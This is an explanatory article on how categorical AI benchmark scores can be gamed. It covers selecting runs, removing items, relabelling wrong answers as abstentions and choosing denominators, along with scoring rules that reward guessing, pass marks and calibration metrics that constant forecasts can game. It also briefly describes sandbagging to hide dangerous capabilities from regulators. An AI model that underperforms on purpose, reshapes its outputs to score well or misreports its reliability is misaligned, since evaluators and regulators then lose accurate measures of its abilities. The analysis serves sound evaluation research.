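# Gaming of categorical AI evaluation scores through selection and reclassification of outputs

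## How outputs become categories and categories become scores

Gaming of categorical AI evaluation scores means raising a reported score by choosing which outputs count, or which category they count in, without improving what the test's makers set out to measure. This is possible because many tests of AI systems end in a count. In such a test, called a benchmark, a developer gives a system a fixed set of questions or tasks, sorts each result into a category such as correct, wrong or declined, and publishes the share in the desired category. Researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre reviewed about 100 critical studies in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025). They note that companies use benchmark results to attract customers and investors, and that under the EU's AI Act, benchmarks help determine which general-purpose models carry systemic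 risk.

Eriksson and colleagues quote Goodhart's law as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, treats the law as a caution about putting statistical measurement under competitive pressure. A categorical score can often stop being a good measure without any change to the system, because someone has to decide how to classify each output.

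### From test item to score

The system receives a test item and returns an output, which may be one answer, one forecast or the record of one run by an agent (a system that carries out a task over many steps). A grader then puts the output into a category. The grader can be a person, a short program or another language model. Whoever computes the score decides which outputs belong in the denominator, the set over which the share runs, and divides. Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, an audit of eight cybersecurity benchmarks, write the chain as a nested function:

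$$S_b(m) = A_b(E_b(I_b(m, P_b(D_b))))$$

Here $D_b$ is the dataset of benchmark $b$, $P_b$ the prompt, $I_b$ the procedure that gets an output from model $m$, $E_b$ the extraction and scoring of the answer (including the choice of denominator), and $A_b$ the method for aggregating the results. The score depends on all of these as well as the model, so it can change even if the model stays the same.

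Even the choice of rule for finding the answer in a response can change the score. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) had an open model, Qwen3-8B, answer 1,319 school mathematics problems once, then applied three plausible rules to the same responses. Taking the last number in each response gave 1,192 correct answers, or 90.37%. Accepting only a number after a marker of four hash signs gave 1,159, or 87.87%. A looser rule, which looked for phrases such as "answer is", gave 720, or 54.59%, because in some responses it picked up intermediate arithmetic.

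A common scheme for defining the categories comes from SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions that OpenAI released in 2024. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) defines an output as correct if it fully contains the reference answer and contradicts none of it, and incorrect if it contradicts the reference answer in any way, even with a hedge. Everything else is "not attempted". A prompted ChatGPT model grades the outputs. Wei and colleagues read 300 graded outputs, 100 from each category, and disagreed with two of the grades. The grader did less well on another check, in which a human annotator answered 1,000 of the questions. It marked 56 of the answers wrong, but the team read those 56 and found that 15 were right. A grader's error rate can therefore be low on average but much higher within a single category.

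Users also draw the boundaries between categories differently. Read literally, the original definition makes an incomplete answer that contradicts nothing "not attempted", but the grading instruction in *Cortex* (2026), a paper on moving context into a model's parameters, counts incomplete answers as incorrect. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a 6,000-question test from the firm Artificial Analysis, adds a fourth category for answers that are nearly complete but not precise enough, such as "25" where the reference is 24.8.

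### One hundred questions, several percentages

Suppose a system takes a test of 100 questions. It answers 60 correctly and 25 wrongly, declines 10 (an abstention, such as "I don't know"), and returns 5 outputs that the grader cannot read. Its accuracy is 60% over all items, 63.2% (60/95) over the readable outputs, and 70.6% (60/85) over the attempted answers. Another common figure is the share of wrong answers among the outputs that are not correct, which here is 25/40, or 62.5%.

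All of these percentages are true of the same outputs, and the choice among them can reverse a ranking. In the SimpleQA results of Wei and colleagues, GPT-4o answered 38.2% of all questions correctly and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 28.9%. On attempted questions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet leads with 44.5% to GPT-4o's 38.0%, because it left 35% of the questions unattempted and GPT-4o left 1%. *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026) therefore tells readers never to interpret accuracy on answered questions without coverage, the share of questions that got an answer (85% in the example).

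The 62.5% figure also has an ambiguous name. Jackson and colleagues call it the hallucination rate, which they define as wrong answers divided by everything that is not fully correct. *When Should LLMs Abstain?* uses the same term for wrong answers divided by all questions, which gives 25% for the example system. Two reports on the same system could therefore list hallucination rates of 62.5% and 25%, and both would be correct by their own definitions.

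There is also no settled rule for the five unreadable outputs. *JMed48k* (2026), a benchmark built on Japanese medical licensing exams, counts refusals and unreadable answers as wrong, so that every model has the same denominator and none can gain by abstaining. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025) leaves unreadable outputs out of accuracy, though it describes them as genuine faults of the models. They made up only 1.3% of a hand-checked sample of 500, so excluding them makes little difference there. *AusClinBench* (2026), a test of Australian clinical policy, also leaves them out but reports that counting them as wrong would lower Claude Fable 5's score from 82.2% to 81.0%.

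How a benchmark treats unreadable outputs can greatly change a score. On one task in the audit by Berriche and colleagues, the model Gemma-4 produced two readable answers to 1,000 questions, and both were correct. The benchmark's rule drops unreadable outputs, which gives a score of 100%. Dividing by all the questions gives 0.2%. Once the auditors had standardised the prompt, the output settings and the extraction, the same model scored 70.9%. The 100% score resulted from the benchmark's rule, without anyone trying to game it.

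### Selection, filtering and reclassification

Selection means producing several outputs, runs or model versions and reporting only the best. If five runs of the example system score 56, 58, 60, 61 and 65, a developer who publishes only the 65 is reporting a real result, but one that is above the average of 60. Developers can also test many versions of a model on a leaderboard and submit the best.

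Filtering removes outputs or test items from the denominator. If the developer reviews the 25 wrong answers and declares 10 of those questions invalid, accuracy rises from 60/100 to 60/90, or 66.7%. The score rises only because the developer looked for invalid questions among the wrong answers alone. Removing 10 questions without looking at the answers would have removed about 6 that the system got right, leaving a score of about 54/90, still 60%.

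Reclassification moves an output to another category, either by relabelling it or by changing its form but not its substance. If 10 of the 25 wrong answers become abstentions, accuracy over all items stays at 60%, but accuracy on attempted items rises to 80% (60/75), and the share of wrong answers among outputs that are not correct falls to 37.5% (15/40). The table compares the two changes. Its F-score is the harmonic mean of accuracy over all items and accuracy on attempted items, which Wei and colleagues offer as a single number for SimpleQA.

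| Measure | Original | 10 wrong answers become abstentions | 10 wrongly answered items declared invalid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct / wrong / declined / unreadable | 60 / 25 / 10 / 5 | 60 / 15 / 20 / 5 | 60 / 15 / 10 / 5 |
| Accuracy, all remaining items | 60.0% | 60.0% | 66.7% |
| Accuracy, readable outputs | 63.2% | 63.2% | 70.6% |
| Accuracy, attempted items | 70.6% | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| F-score | 64.9% | 68.6% | 72.7% |
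| Wrong answers among all not correct | 62.5% | 37.5% | 50.0% |
| Coverage | 85.0% | 75.0% | 83.3% |

Pairs of real models differ in much the same way. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), a test of how well models describe people, places and other entities, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B both gave descriptions that matched the reference for 38.80% of items, but their hallucination rates were 30.00% and 58.67%, respectively. Nearly all of the difference comes from how often each model declined to answer.

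Whether a shift like that is gaming depends on where the abstentions came from. A system that withdrew 17 of its 85 attempted answers at random would lose, on average, 12 correct ones and 5 wrong ones, leaving its accuracy at 70.6% (48 out of 68). Reaching 80% requires picking out the wrong answers. If the system did this using its own estimate of how likely each answer was to be right, a benchmark designed to measure that ability should reward it. If a person with the answer key relabelled ten errors as refusals afterwards, the results table would be the same, but the system would be no better than before.

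In a less clear case between these, only the wording changes. *MedMemoryBench* (2026), which tests the memory of healthcare assistants, detects refusals by matching key phrases, such as a statement that the relevant information was not found. A wrong answer containing such a phrase might well be counted as a refusal. Lists of guesses pose a related problem. In *SimpleQA Verified*, a revised version of the OpenAI test, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) rewrote the grading instructions to avoid rewarding such lists. An output that names several candidates without settling on one counts as not attempted.

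### What developers do and what systems learn

A developer can change a score using outputs that already exist, by picking which run to publish, striking out items or rewriting the grader's rule. Training can also change a system's outputs themselves by favouring one kind over another, even if no one intends it. Jackson and colleagues argue, following earlier work, that most benchmarks favour guessing, because a guess has some chance of earning a point and an abstention has none, and that models therefore come out of the later stages of training overconfident.

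If the raw outputs are kept, an outsider can grade them again and undo a developer's relabelling, which is one reason Berriche and colleagues want evaluators to store them. Regrading under the same rule does not correct for a habit the system has learned, because the stored outputs already contain it. To detect such a habit, someone has to run the system again under a different scoring rule and see whether its answers change.

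Developers can also game an evaluation to lower a model's score when they benefit from having its outputs categorised as failures. Eriksson and colleagues describe "sandbagging", in which a developer has a model underperform on a test, for example to hide a dangerous capability from regulators.

### Correction or gaming

Benchmarks contain mistakes that need to be corrected. Wei and colleagues estimate that SimpleQA has an error rate of around 3%. Removing items or regrading answers is therefore little evidence of gaming on its own. It matters more whether the developer set the rule before seeing the results, applied it to every system, and disclosed it.

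*SimpleQA Verified* is a good test case because Haas and colleagues filtered heavily, reclassified some answers, and work at Google, whose model ranked first. They cut the test from 4,326 questions to 1,000, removing near-duplicates, questions with conflicting sources and questions whose source websites restrict AI crawlers, among others. They also gave numerical answers an accepted range. For example, one question asks how many UN Volunteers served in 2019, and the reference answer is 8,282. An answer of 8,333 was previously graded as wrong but now counts as correct.

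Haas and colleagues are very open about how their changes affected scores. They report Gemini 2.5 Pro's F-score after every step, from 55.1% at the start, up to 58.4% after the change to numerical answers, and down to 55.6% at the end. They also used the same grader for every model on both versions of the test, and Gemini's lead over GPT-5 shrank from 4.6 points to 3.3. The timing of the rules is more questionable, since one filter uses model results by design. When they had a choice of questions, they preferred those that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had all answered wrongly, to keep the test hard. That may be part of the reason GPT-4o scores 3.5 points lower on the new version. The changes look like honest correction, with a selection effect that readers can see and allow for.

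Fixing the rule in advance is the hardest condition to meet in practice, because people tend to notice faulty questions when good systems fail them. Berriche and colleagues flagged 1,140 questions on which most of their models disagreed with the answer key, and an automated checker with web search examined 998 of them. It confirmed 238 errors in the key and found 653 to be false alarms. A developer who removed every flagged question would raise the scores by removing mostly sound questions. A fair procedure can start from the models' failures, but it needs to check each question without regard to whose score would benefit.

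A score can also meet all the conditions and still be a poor one. The rule that gave Gemma-4 its 100% was part of the benchmark, open to inspection and the same for every model. The remedy for that kind of failure is more reporting. Berriche and colleagues ask benchmark makers to publish their denominator policy and the rate of invalid responses along with the score. *AusClinBench* comes close to this. It also avoided a small act of selection by not rerunning the unreadable cases, which it treated as real model behaviour.

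### Kinds of evidence

The evidence on gaming comes from mathematical proofs, experiments and leaderboard records. Proofs establish what a scoring rule rewards under stated assumptions, but not whether anyone acts on that incentive. Experiments that change the scoring rule and compare the answers can show that a particular model responds to the change, at least under the test conditions. Leaderboard records can show how many versions a developer tried and which one it published, which gives some idea of the advantage gained but seldom of the developer's motive.

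Re-scoring old outputs under a new rule isolates the rule's effect exactly, because nothing else has changed. It does not show why the original rule was used. Official reports, such as hiring audits, driverless-car test records and developers' own assessments of dangerous capabilities, show what happens when a category has legal or commercial consequences, though the company concerned may have assigned the categories itself. Statistical audits can give reason to suspect selection or relabelling from published figures alone, but confirming or ruling it out usually requires the raw outputs.

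## Theory: what scoring rules reward at the line between categories

The system in the 100-question example declined 10 questions. Suppose it had a best guess for each, with a 20% chance of being right. If it had guessed, the 10 abstentions would on average have become 2 correct answers and 8 wrong ones. Its accuracy over all items would have risen from 60% to 62%, and its users would have received 8 more false statements, which would not have lowered its score because accuracy over all items counts a wrong answer the same as an abstention.

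### Why guessing beats declining

Let $p$ be the probability that the system's best answer is correct. If a correct answer earns 1 point, and a wrong answer or an abstention earns 0, the expected score from answering is

$$p \times 1 + (1-p) \times 0 = p$$

and the expected score from abstaining is 0. Answering is therefore never worse, and it is better whenever $p$ is above zero. Even a guess at a stranger's birthday, with one chance in 365, beats "I don't know".

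*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) proves this in a more general form. It treats the test-taker's uncertainty as a probability distribution over possible answer keys. Every key gives a point to at least one substantive response and nothing to abstentions. Since the number of possible responses is finite, at least one substantive response must have some chance of earning the point, so abstaining is never the best choice. The proof makes no assumption about how the system works. The team's earlier preprint, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), points out that the result also covers models that can search the web, because guessing still scores better on average than abstaining whenever the search fails.

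Other scores computed from the same counts set different thresholds for when answering raises the score. Suppose a system attempts $k$ of $n$ items and gets $c$ right, then answers one more question that it would otherwise have declined, with probability $p$ of being correct. Its accuracy on attempted items goes from $c/k$ to an expected $(c+p)/(k+1)$, which is higher only if $p$ is above the current accuracy. A developer could maximise this score by having the system answer only the question it is surest of. The F-score is $2c/(n+k)$, and an extra answer raises its expected value when $p$ is above half the current F-score. A weak system therefore gains more from guessing than a strong one. With an F-score of 20%, any answer with more than a 10% chance of being right raises the expected score.

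A system never improves its share of wrong answers among outputs that are not correct, $i/(n-c)$, by answering a question instead of declining it, even when it is certain of the answer. In the example, answering one declined question wrongly raises the share from 62.5% to 65% (26/40). Answering it correctly also raises the share, to 64.1% (25/39), because the denominator excludes correct answers.

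| Score | Answering instead of declining helps when | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, all items | $p$ is above zero | Any chance at all |
| F-score | $p$ is above half the current F-score | Above 32.4% |
| Accuracy, attempted items | $p$ is above the current accuracy on attempted items | Above 70.6% |
| Wrong answers among all not correct | Never | Never |

### Putting a price on errors

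A test's makers can choose the line directly by giving abstentions a reward $t$ between 0 and 1. Answering still has an expected score of $p$, so it pays only when $p$ is greater than $t$. The same rule can take the form of a penalty for errors. Subtracting $t$ from every score and dividing by $1-t$ gives

$$\text{correct: } 1, \qquad \text{abstain: } 0, \qquad \text{wrong: } -\frac{t}{1-t}$$

This rescaling does not change which option has the higher expected score. Under the penalty, answering beats abstaining when $p - (1-p)\,t/(1-t) > 0$, which simplifies to $p > t$.

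The table shows this for a single answer with an 80% chance of being right and for the example system, which has 60 correct answers, 25 errors and 15 outputs that score 0 (10 declined, 5 unreadable).

| Threshold $t$ | Penalty for an error | Expected score of an 80% answer | Example system's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 60 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.6 | 35 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 0.2 | −15 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −1.0 | −165 |

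(The preprint misprints the penalty at 0.75 as 2. The formula and the published article both give 3.)

At a threshold of 0.75, the example system would score higher by declining every question, which would give it a score of 0. The two scales rank systems identically but give readers very different impressions. With an abstention reward of 0.9, a system that declines all 100 questions scores 90 out of 100, and the example system scores 73.5. Readers who saw only the 90 would probably not guess that the system had answered no questions.

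*On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) derived the rule for pattern recognition, where a machine that sorts images or characters can reject a hard case and leave it to a person. The machine should reject a case when the probability $p$ of its most likely class falls below a threshold set by the relative losses from errors and rejections. If an error has a loss of 10 and a manual check has a loss of 1, rejecting gives the lower expected loss when $10(1-p) > 1$, that is, when $p$ is below 0.9.

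Chow also showed that the error rate can be calculated from how rejections increase with the threshold. If raising the threshold from 80% to 81% makes the machine reject another 1,000 cases, about 200 of them would have been errors, because each had roughly an 80% chance of being right. Adding up such steps gives the total number of errors without an answer key.

This analysis assumes that the probabilities are accurate. Fumera, Roli and Giacinto (2000), in *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability*, show that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimates contain errors, and they propose separate thresholds for different classes. For language models, the usual worry is overconfidence. If a model estimates its chance of being right at 90% and the penalty for a wrong answer is 3, answering has an estimated gain of 0.6 points. If its true chance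 is 60%, answering loses 0.6 points on average, so the model answers when abstaining would score better.

### The argument of Kalai and colleagues

Kalai and colleagues use the guessing result to explain why language models still hallucinate, or state plausible falsehoods with confidence. The first part of their explanation concerns pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. They prove that some errors arise there even if the training text contains none, because many facts follow no pattern a model could learn. In a simplified setting, the hallucination rate after pretraining is at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

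The second part concerns the later training stages, which are supposed to remove such errors. Developers choose data, methods and finished models partly by their benchmark scores, and on most of those benchmarks "I don't know" counts as a failure. The preprint compares a model that indicates its uncertainty with a similar one that always guesses. The guessing model scores higher on accuracy, so a developer who selects models by accuracy will keep that one.

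Two OpenAI models show the effect on SimpleQA. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% of the questions correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and declined the rest. o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly. o4-mini is 4.6 points ahead on accuracy, although it made nearly four times as many errors. With a penalty of 1 per error, GPT-5-mini would score −4.8 and o4-mini −56.2.

Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten influential evaluations to find out how common such scoring is. They classed nine as binary, with no credit for "I don't know": GPQA, MMLU-Pro, IFEval, Omni-MATH, BIG-Bench Hard, the hardest level of MATH, MuSR, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam. The tenth, WildBench, has a language model rate replies to real user requests on a 10-point scale. A reply that does not help the user gets 3 or 4, and a fair reply with factual errors or hallucinations gets 5 or 6, so "I don't know" may well score below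 a partly invented answer.

Ravikumar (2026), in *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, finds the same for the older benchmarks MMLU, HellaSwag, HumanEval and GSM8K. MMLU and HellaSwag are multiple-choice tests with four options per question, so a random guess has an expected score of 0.25, while an abstention scores 0.

Neither review is a random sample, and the larger one describes leaderboards from mid-2025. Together they make a good case that the incentive is widespread, but it is less certain how much of today's hallucination the incentive causes. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that hallucination rates have fallen substantially since the early models, and they fell while most benchmarks still rewarded guesses. Ravikumar credits training for honesty with part of the improvement and calls benchmark reform necessary but not sufficient. Three of the four researchers who wrote the hallucination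 papers disclose that they work or have worked at OpenAI. This does not affect the proofs, but it is a reason to want independent evidence that public benchmarks sustain hallucination.

### Open rubrics and the objections to them

Kalai and colleagues propose "open rubrics", in which test makers state the scoring rule in the question itself. They want these added to established benchmarks, instead of more hallucination tests that few people look at. For a threshold of 0.75, test makers would instruct the model to answer only if it is more than 75% confident, and would explain that an error loses 3 points and "I don't know" loses none. For ordinary accuracy scoring, they would instruct it to make its best guess. Kalai and colleagues cite human precedents, including India's JEE and NEET entrance exams and earlier versions of the American SAT, in which examiners penalised wrong answers and told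 candidates so.

If the prompt states the threshold, a single model can adapt to different penalties, guessing when errors carry no penalty and abstaining more often when the penalty is high. Without that information, a model that often abstains scores best under some penalties and one that often guesses scores best under others, so no model is best under all of them unless it is always right. In a trial of four models by Kalai and colleagues, abstentions rose with the stated threshold in all cases but one.

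One objection is that nobody knows the right threshold, since a wrong guess at an acronym does little harm but a wrong figure for the capacity of a lift could kill someone. According to the preprint, an explicit threshold supports objective grading even if the number is somewhat arbitrary, and test makers can use several. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) study a related problem in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, where a system must answer yes or no. Scoring such a system by accuracy amounts to assuming that a false alarm and a miss are equally bad. When it is uncertain how bad each error is, they recommend averaging the system's losses over the plausible range of thresholds, such as 5% to 20% for a decision about a biopsy. The same approach would suit open rubrics. For example, a legal benchmark might average over thresholds from 0.75 to 0.95 and leave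 out those that no lawyer would accept.

Kalai and colleagues also concede that users rarely state a confidence threshold. A model could learn to abstain when it sees a rubric but keep bluffing in ordinary conversation. Closed rubrics are closer to real use in this respect, and with suitable penalties they could test whether a model can judge for itself how serious an error would be.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a post about the research, argues that improving accuracy will not eliminate hallucinations, because some questions have no available answer whatever a model's size or search tools. It also argues that hallucinations are avoidable, because a model can abstain when it is uncertain.

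The three categories of correct, incorrect and "I don't know" are crude because, as the preprint concedes, they leave out the size of an error and the many ways of hedging. Asking models to state their confidence instead creates other problems. Humanity's Last Exam reports a calibration error, which measures how far stated confidence differs from accuracy. Kalai and colleagues note that a model that answered every question wrongly with 0% confidence would have a calibration error of zero, the best possible score.

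### When withholding wins

Tests can also err by rewarding non-answers. *TruthfulQA*, which Lin, Hilton and Evans published in 2021, asks questions that many people answer with a misconception. An answer counts as truthful if it asserts nothing false, so a system that always replied "I have no comment" would be 100% truthful. Lin and colleagues therefore also graded whether each answer was informative, and reported the share of answers that were both truthful and informative. A system can still raise its truthfulness score by declining to answer, so that score is misleading when quoted alone.

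*Know2Guess* (2026) tests real models on a mix of questions they should answer and questions on which they should abstain. Qwen3-8B abstained on every question where it should have, but also on 36% of those it should have answered. Qwen3.5-9B abstained on 92% of the questions where it should have and on under 6% of the others. Its combined reliability score was higher, at 0.570 compared with 0.472 for Qwen3-8B. In *KGHaluBench*, GPT-oss-20B declined 56% of the questions, and GPT-5-Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 each declined about half. *KGHaluBench* warns that abstaining this much can severely limit a model's usefulness.

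Safety tests often have the same weakness. Suppose a test consists of 100 harmful requests and reports the share for which the system gave no harmful help. A system that refuses everything scores 100%. The result by Flores and colleagues on yes-or-no decisions implies that if the penalty is $c$ for a needless refusal and $1-c$ for harmful help, a system with accurate probabilities should refuse when the chance that a request is harmful exceeds $c$. A test without harmless requests sets $c$ to zero, so any suspicion justifies a refusal. Ordinary accuracy instead encourages answering, because any chance of being right is a reason to guess. Adding 100 harmless requests to the safety test and counting each refusal of one as an error would lower the score of the system that refuses everything to 50%.

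Ravikumar argues for separating safety refusals from abstentions due to ignorance, because they have different causes and call for different tests. On the standard prompt of *Know2Guess*, the graders classed 67% of the outputs of a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, as policy refusals, although the benchmark measures knowledge. Such a model could get an excellent score on a safety test that counted every refusal as safe.

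### How AA-Omniscience scores silence

AA-Omniscience, the knowledge test from Artificial Analysis, uses a fixed penalty of 1. With $c$ correct answers, $m$ partially correct ones, $i$ incorrect ones and $a$ abstentions, Jackson and colleagues define its index as

$$\text{Index} = 100 \cdot \frac{c-i}{c+m+i+a}$$

Answering rather than abstaining raises the expected index score when the chance of being right is above 50%, at least if every answer is either correct or wrong. It never improves the test's hallucination rate, which is the share of wrong answers among outputs that are not correct, as derived earlier. The test's prompt instructs models to answer only if they are confident and states that abstaining is better than being wrong.

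Partially correct answers score 0 on the index, the same as abstentions, which gives a system an incentive to be vague. If the reference answer is 24.8 and a system is unsure whether it is 24.8 or 25.3, giving either number risks losing a point. The system can probably avoid the penalty by answering "25", which is partially correct. Compared with a wrong guess, this lowers its error count by one without improving its knowledge.

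A system that declined every question would score 0. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that it would have come fourth among the 36 models in their 2025 paper, since only three scored above zero. No model they tested came close to declining everything. The lowest share of questions attempted was 42%, and the next lowest was 65%. But the penalty did change the order of real models. Claude 4.5 Haiku answered 16% of the questions correctly and GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, 39%. Their hallucination rates of 26% and 81% imply index scores of about −6 and −10, which put Claude 4.5 Haiku ahead despite far fewer correct answers.

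Scores have since risen considerably. Artificial Analysis launched *AA-Omniscience v1.1* in October 2026, keeping both definitions and calling the index the Net Score. A different model leads on each measure. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score, at 54. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68%, and a net score of 46. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%, but is not among the top three on net score, so it must have answered fewer than half of the questions correctly.

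The published figures imply that Fable 5.1 answered about 22% of the questions wrongly, which gives it a hallucination rate of close to 70%. They also imply that Gemini 4 Carbon, with a hallucination rate of 11%, answered about 59% correctly and 5% wrongly. If their outputs stayed the same, the two leaders would be about level with a penalty of 0.5 instead of 1, and Fable 5.1 would lead by 9 points with no penalty, so their ranking depends on the choice of threshold.

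The hallucination rate is useful but particularly easy to misread, because it does not measure how many questions a model can answer. In September 2026, before version 1.1, the very small model MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate on Jackson and colleagues' leaderboard, at 1%, while GPT-6 Astra led the index with 44. By definition, 99% of MiniCPM5-1B's outputs that were not correct must have been abstentions or partial answers.

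### Pass marks

A pass mark also divides results into categories, and it changes where effort has the most effect. Suppose that five pupils would score 30, 55, 58, 80 and 95 on an exam with a pass mark of 60, and that each hour of tutoring adds one point. A teacher with seven hours can raise the average by 1.4 points whichever pupils she helps. If the school reports the share who pass, she can raise it most by spending five hours on the pupil at 55 and two on the pupil at 58, which increases the number of passes from two to four. The pupil at 30 would need 30 hours to pass, and the top two would pass without help.

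When results vary by chance, the probability of passing rises gradually rather than jumping at the pass mark, but extra points still matter most near it. Suppose the pass mark is 60 and exam scores vary around a pupil's true level with a standard deviation of 5 points. A pupil whose true level is 58 passes about 34% of the time, and raising that level by two points increases the chance to 50%. The same gain barely changes the chances of a pupil at 30 or 80.

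Neal and Schanzenbach found this pattern in Chicago's public schools, in *Left Behind by Design* (2010). They compared fifth-graders' scores before and after a 1996 school district reform and the federal No Child Left Behind Act, both of which judged schools by how many pupils reached a set standard. Reading and mathematics scores rose for pupils in the middle of the range. The weakest pupils did not improve, and the evidence for the strongest was mixed. The study compares successive year groups, not schools assigned at random, so other changes could have contributed. Still, the gains were largest where a pass mark makes help most valuable, and similar results after two separate reforms make coincidence less likely. Pupils near the line did learn more, so the rise in the pass rate was partly real, but it was a poor guide to how the other pupils were doing.

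Coarse categories can also increase effort, as Dubey and Geanakoplos show in *Grading Exams: 100, 99, 98, … or A, B, C?* (2010). In their model, students care about their rank in the class. For example, a strong student might score 70 without working and 85 with work, and a weaker one 50 or 60. If the teacher publishes exact marks, the strong student comes first either way and has no reason to work. If the teacher publishes only letters, with an A starting at 80, the strong student has to work to avoid sharing a B with the weaker one. Dubey and Geanakoplos conclude that when abilities differ widely, the best fixed grading scale is always coarse and awards fewer As than there are top students.

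The model only partly applies to AI developers. Like the model's students, developers care about rank, and a demanding category could push a leading laboratory to improve. But the students can raise their grades only through work that raises their scores, whereas a developer may also be able to rerun a test, drop items or change the grader. These shortcuts are most valuable to a developer whose system scores just below a cut-off. Where reaching a cut-off triggers safety duties, a developer may prefer to keep its system's score just below it.

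### All-or-nothing and partial credit

The same choice arises when scoring each task in a test of AI agents. Suppose a task has ten steps and an agent completes each one independently with probability $q$. Its expected score is $q$ with partial credit and $q^{10}$ with all-or-nothing scoring.

| Chance of completing each step | Partial credit | All-or-nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 10.7% |
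| 90% | 90% | 34.9% |
| 95% | 95% | 59.9% |
| 99% | 99% | 90.4% |

On a task with ten independent steps, raising the success rate per step from 90% to 95% adds 5 points under partial credit and 25 under all-or-nothing scoring. All-or-nothing scoring can therefore make steady progress look like a sudden jump. An agent that completes nine steps also scores the same as one that completes none, so a developer gains most by working on tasks that the agent almost finishes. SWE-bench, which tests whether a model can fix real software problems, uses all-or-nothing scoring. Kalai and colleagues observe that it does not distinguish a wrong fix from a response that admits uncertainty.

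Partial credit has a different loophole. If every task has nine easy steps and one hard one, an agent that always skips the hard step scores 90% without finishing any task. Such an agent would fail every customer who needs a completed tax return. The nine steps may also do harm if they leave files half changed, and a simple count of completed steps doesn't measure that harm.

Some newer tests combine the two approaches. Artificial Analysis describes AutomationBench-AA, a test of office software tasks, as scoring the share of each task's objectives that an agent completes without breaking its guardrails. Its version of Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark checks documents against a list of criteria, but gives no credit to a document that meets them all if it contains a material hallucination. This rule discourages invented content only in documents that would otherwise pass, because the score cannot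 fall below zero.

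## Theory: how forecasts can be moved between probability bins

Some tests ask a system for the probability that an event will happen or that its own answer is right. The grader then sorts the forecasts into categories called bins, each covering a single probability or a range, and scores the forecasts in each bin together. The system chooses the bin by stating a probability, and under many common measures it can improve its score by stating one that differs from its best estimate.

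### Expected calibration error

A forecaster is calibrated if the events it gives a 70% chance happen 70% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. The usual measure of departure from this is the expected calibration error, or ECE. Let $r_t$ be the forecast for event $t$, let $y_t$ be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, and let $T$ be the number of forecasts. For each value $v$ that the forecaster used, the grader adds up the differences between forecasts and outcomes, then adds the sizes of these totals:

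$$\text{ECE} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{v}\left|\sum_{t:\,r_t = v}(r_t - y_t)\right|$$

If a forecaster says 0.7 for 100 events and 64 of them happen, the forecasts add up to 70 and the outcomes to 64. The 0.7 forecasts therefore contribute the difference, 6, to the sum.

A system that states its confidence to several decimal places may use each value only once. Graders therefore usually divide the scale into $m$ bins $B_1, \dots, B_m$, such as 0 to 0.1 and 0.1 to 0.2, and compute one total per bin:

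$$\text{Binned ECE} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left|\sum_{t \in B_i}(r_t - y_t)\right|$$

Errors in opposite directions cancel if they fall in the same bin. Suppose a system assigns a probability of 0.62 to each of 50 events, of which 26 happen, and 0.68 to each of another 50, of which 39 happen. The forecasts imply 31 events in the first group and 34 in the second, so the first count is 5 too low and the second 5 too high. With a single bin from 0.6 to 0.7, the error is zero. With bins half as wide, the error is (5 + 5)/100, or 0.10.

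A forecaster can exploit this cancellation by putting every forecast in one bin. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (Hartline, Hu and Wu, 2025) considers events whose true probabilities lie anywhere between 1/3 and 2/3. An honest forecaster states a different number each time, so each forecast is alone at its value and misses the outcome, which is 0 or 1, by at least 1/3. The honest forecaster's ECE is therefore at least 1/3. A forecaster who says 0.5 every time doesn't distinguish likelier events from less likely ones, but has an ECE of about 0.04 on average over 100 events, because errors in opposite directions largely cancel.

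Hartline and colleagues prove that replacing all of a forecaster's forecasts with their average never raises the ECE, whatever the outcomes. For ECE itself, this follows because the absolute value of a sum cannot exceed the sum of the absolute values of its parts. They show that the same holds for binned ECE and the other commonly used calibration measures.

Binning reduces the advantage but does not remove it. In *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2025) compare an honest forecaster whose probabilities cover the whole scale with one who always says 1/2, when about half the events happen. With $m$ bins and $T$ forecasts, the honest forecaster's error from chance alone is of order $\sqrt{m/T}$, compared with $\sqrt{1/T}$ for the constant forecaster. With 100 bins, the honest forecaster's error is about ten times as large.

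### One hundred blocks of three events

A forecaster who learns each outcome before making the next forecast can do better still by using later forecasts to offset earlier bad luck. *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* (Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues, 2024) shows this with events in blocks of three. In each block, the first event has a 50% chance of happening, the second never happens and the third always happens. The forecaster knows these probabilities in advance.

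Over 100 blocks, the honest forecaster makes 300 forecasts, giving 1/2, 0 and 1 in each block. If the coin lands heads 56 times, the forecasts of 0 and 1 are all correct, but the 100 forecasts of 1/2 come true 56 times instead of 50. The total error is 6, or 0.02 per forecast. A deviation of 6 or more happens about 27% of the time.

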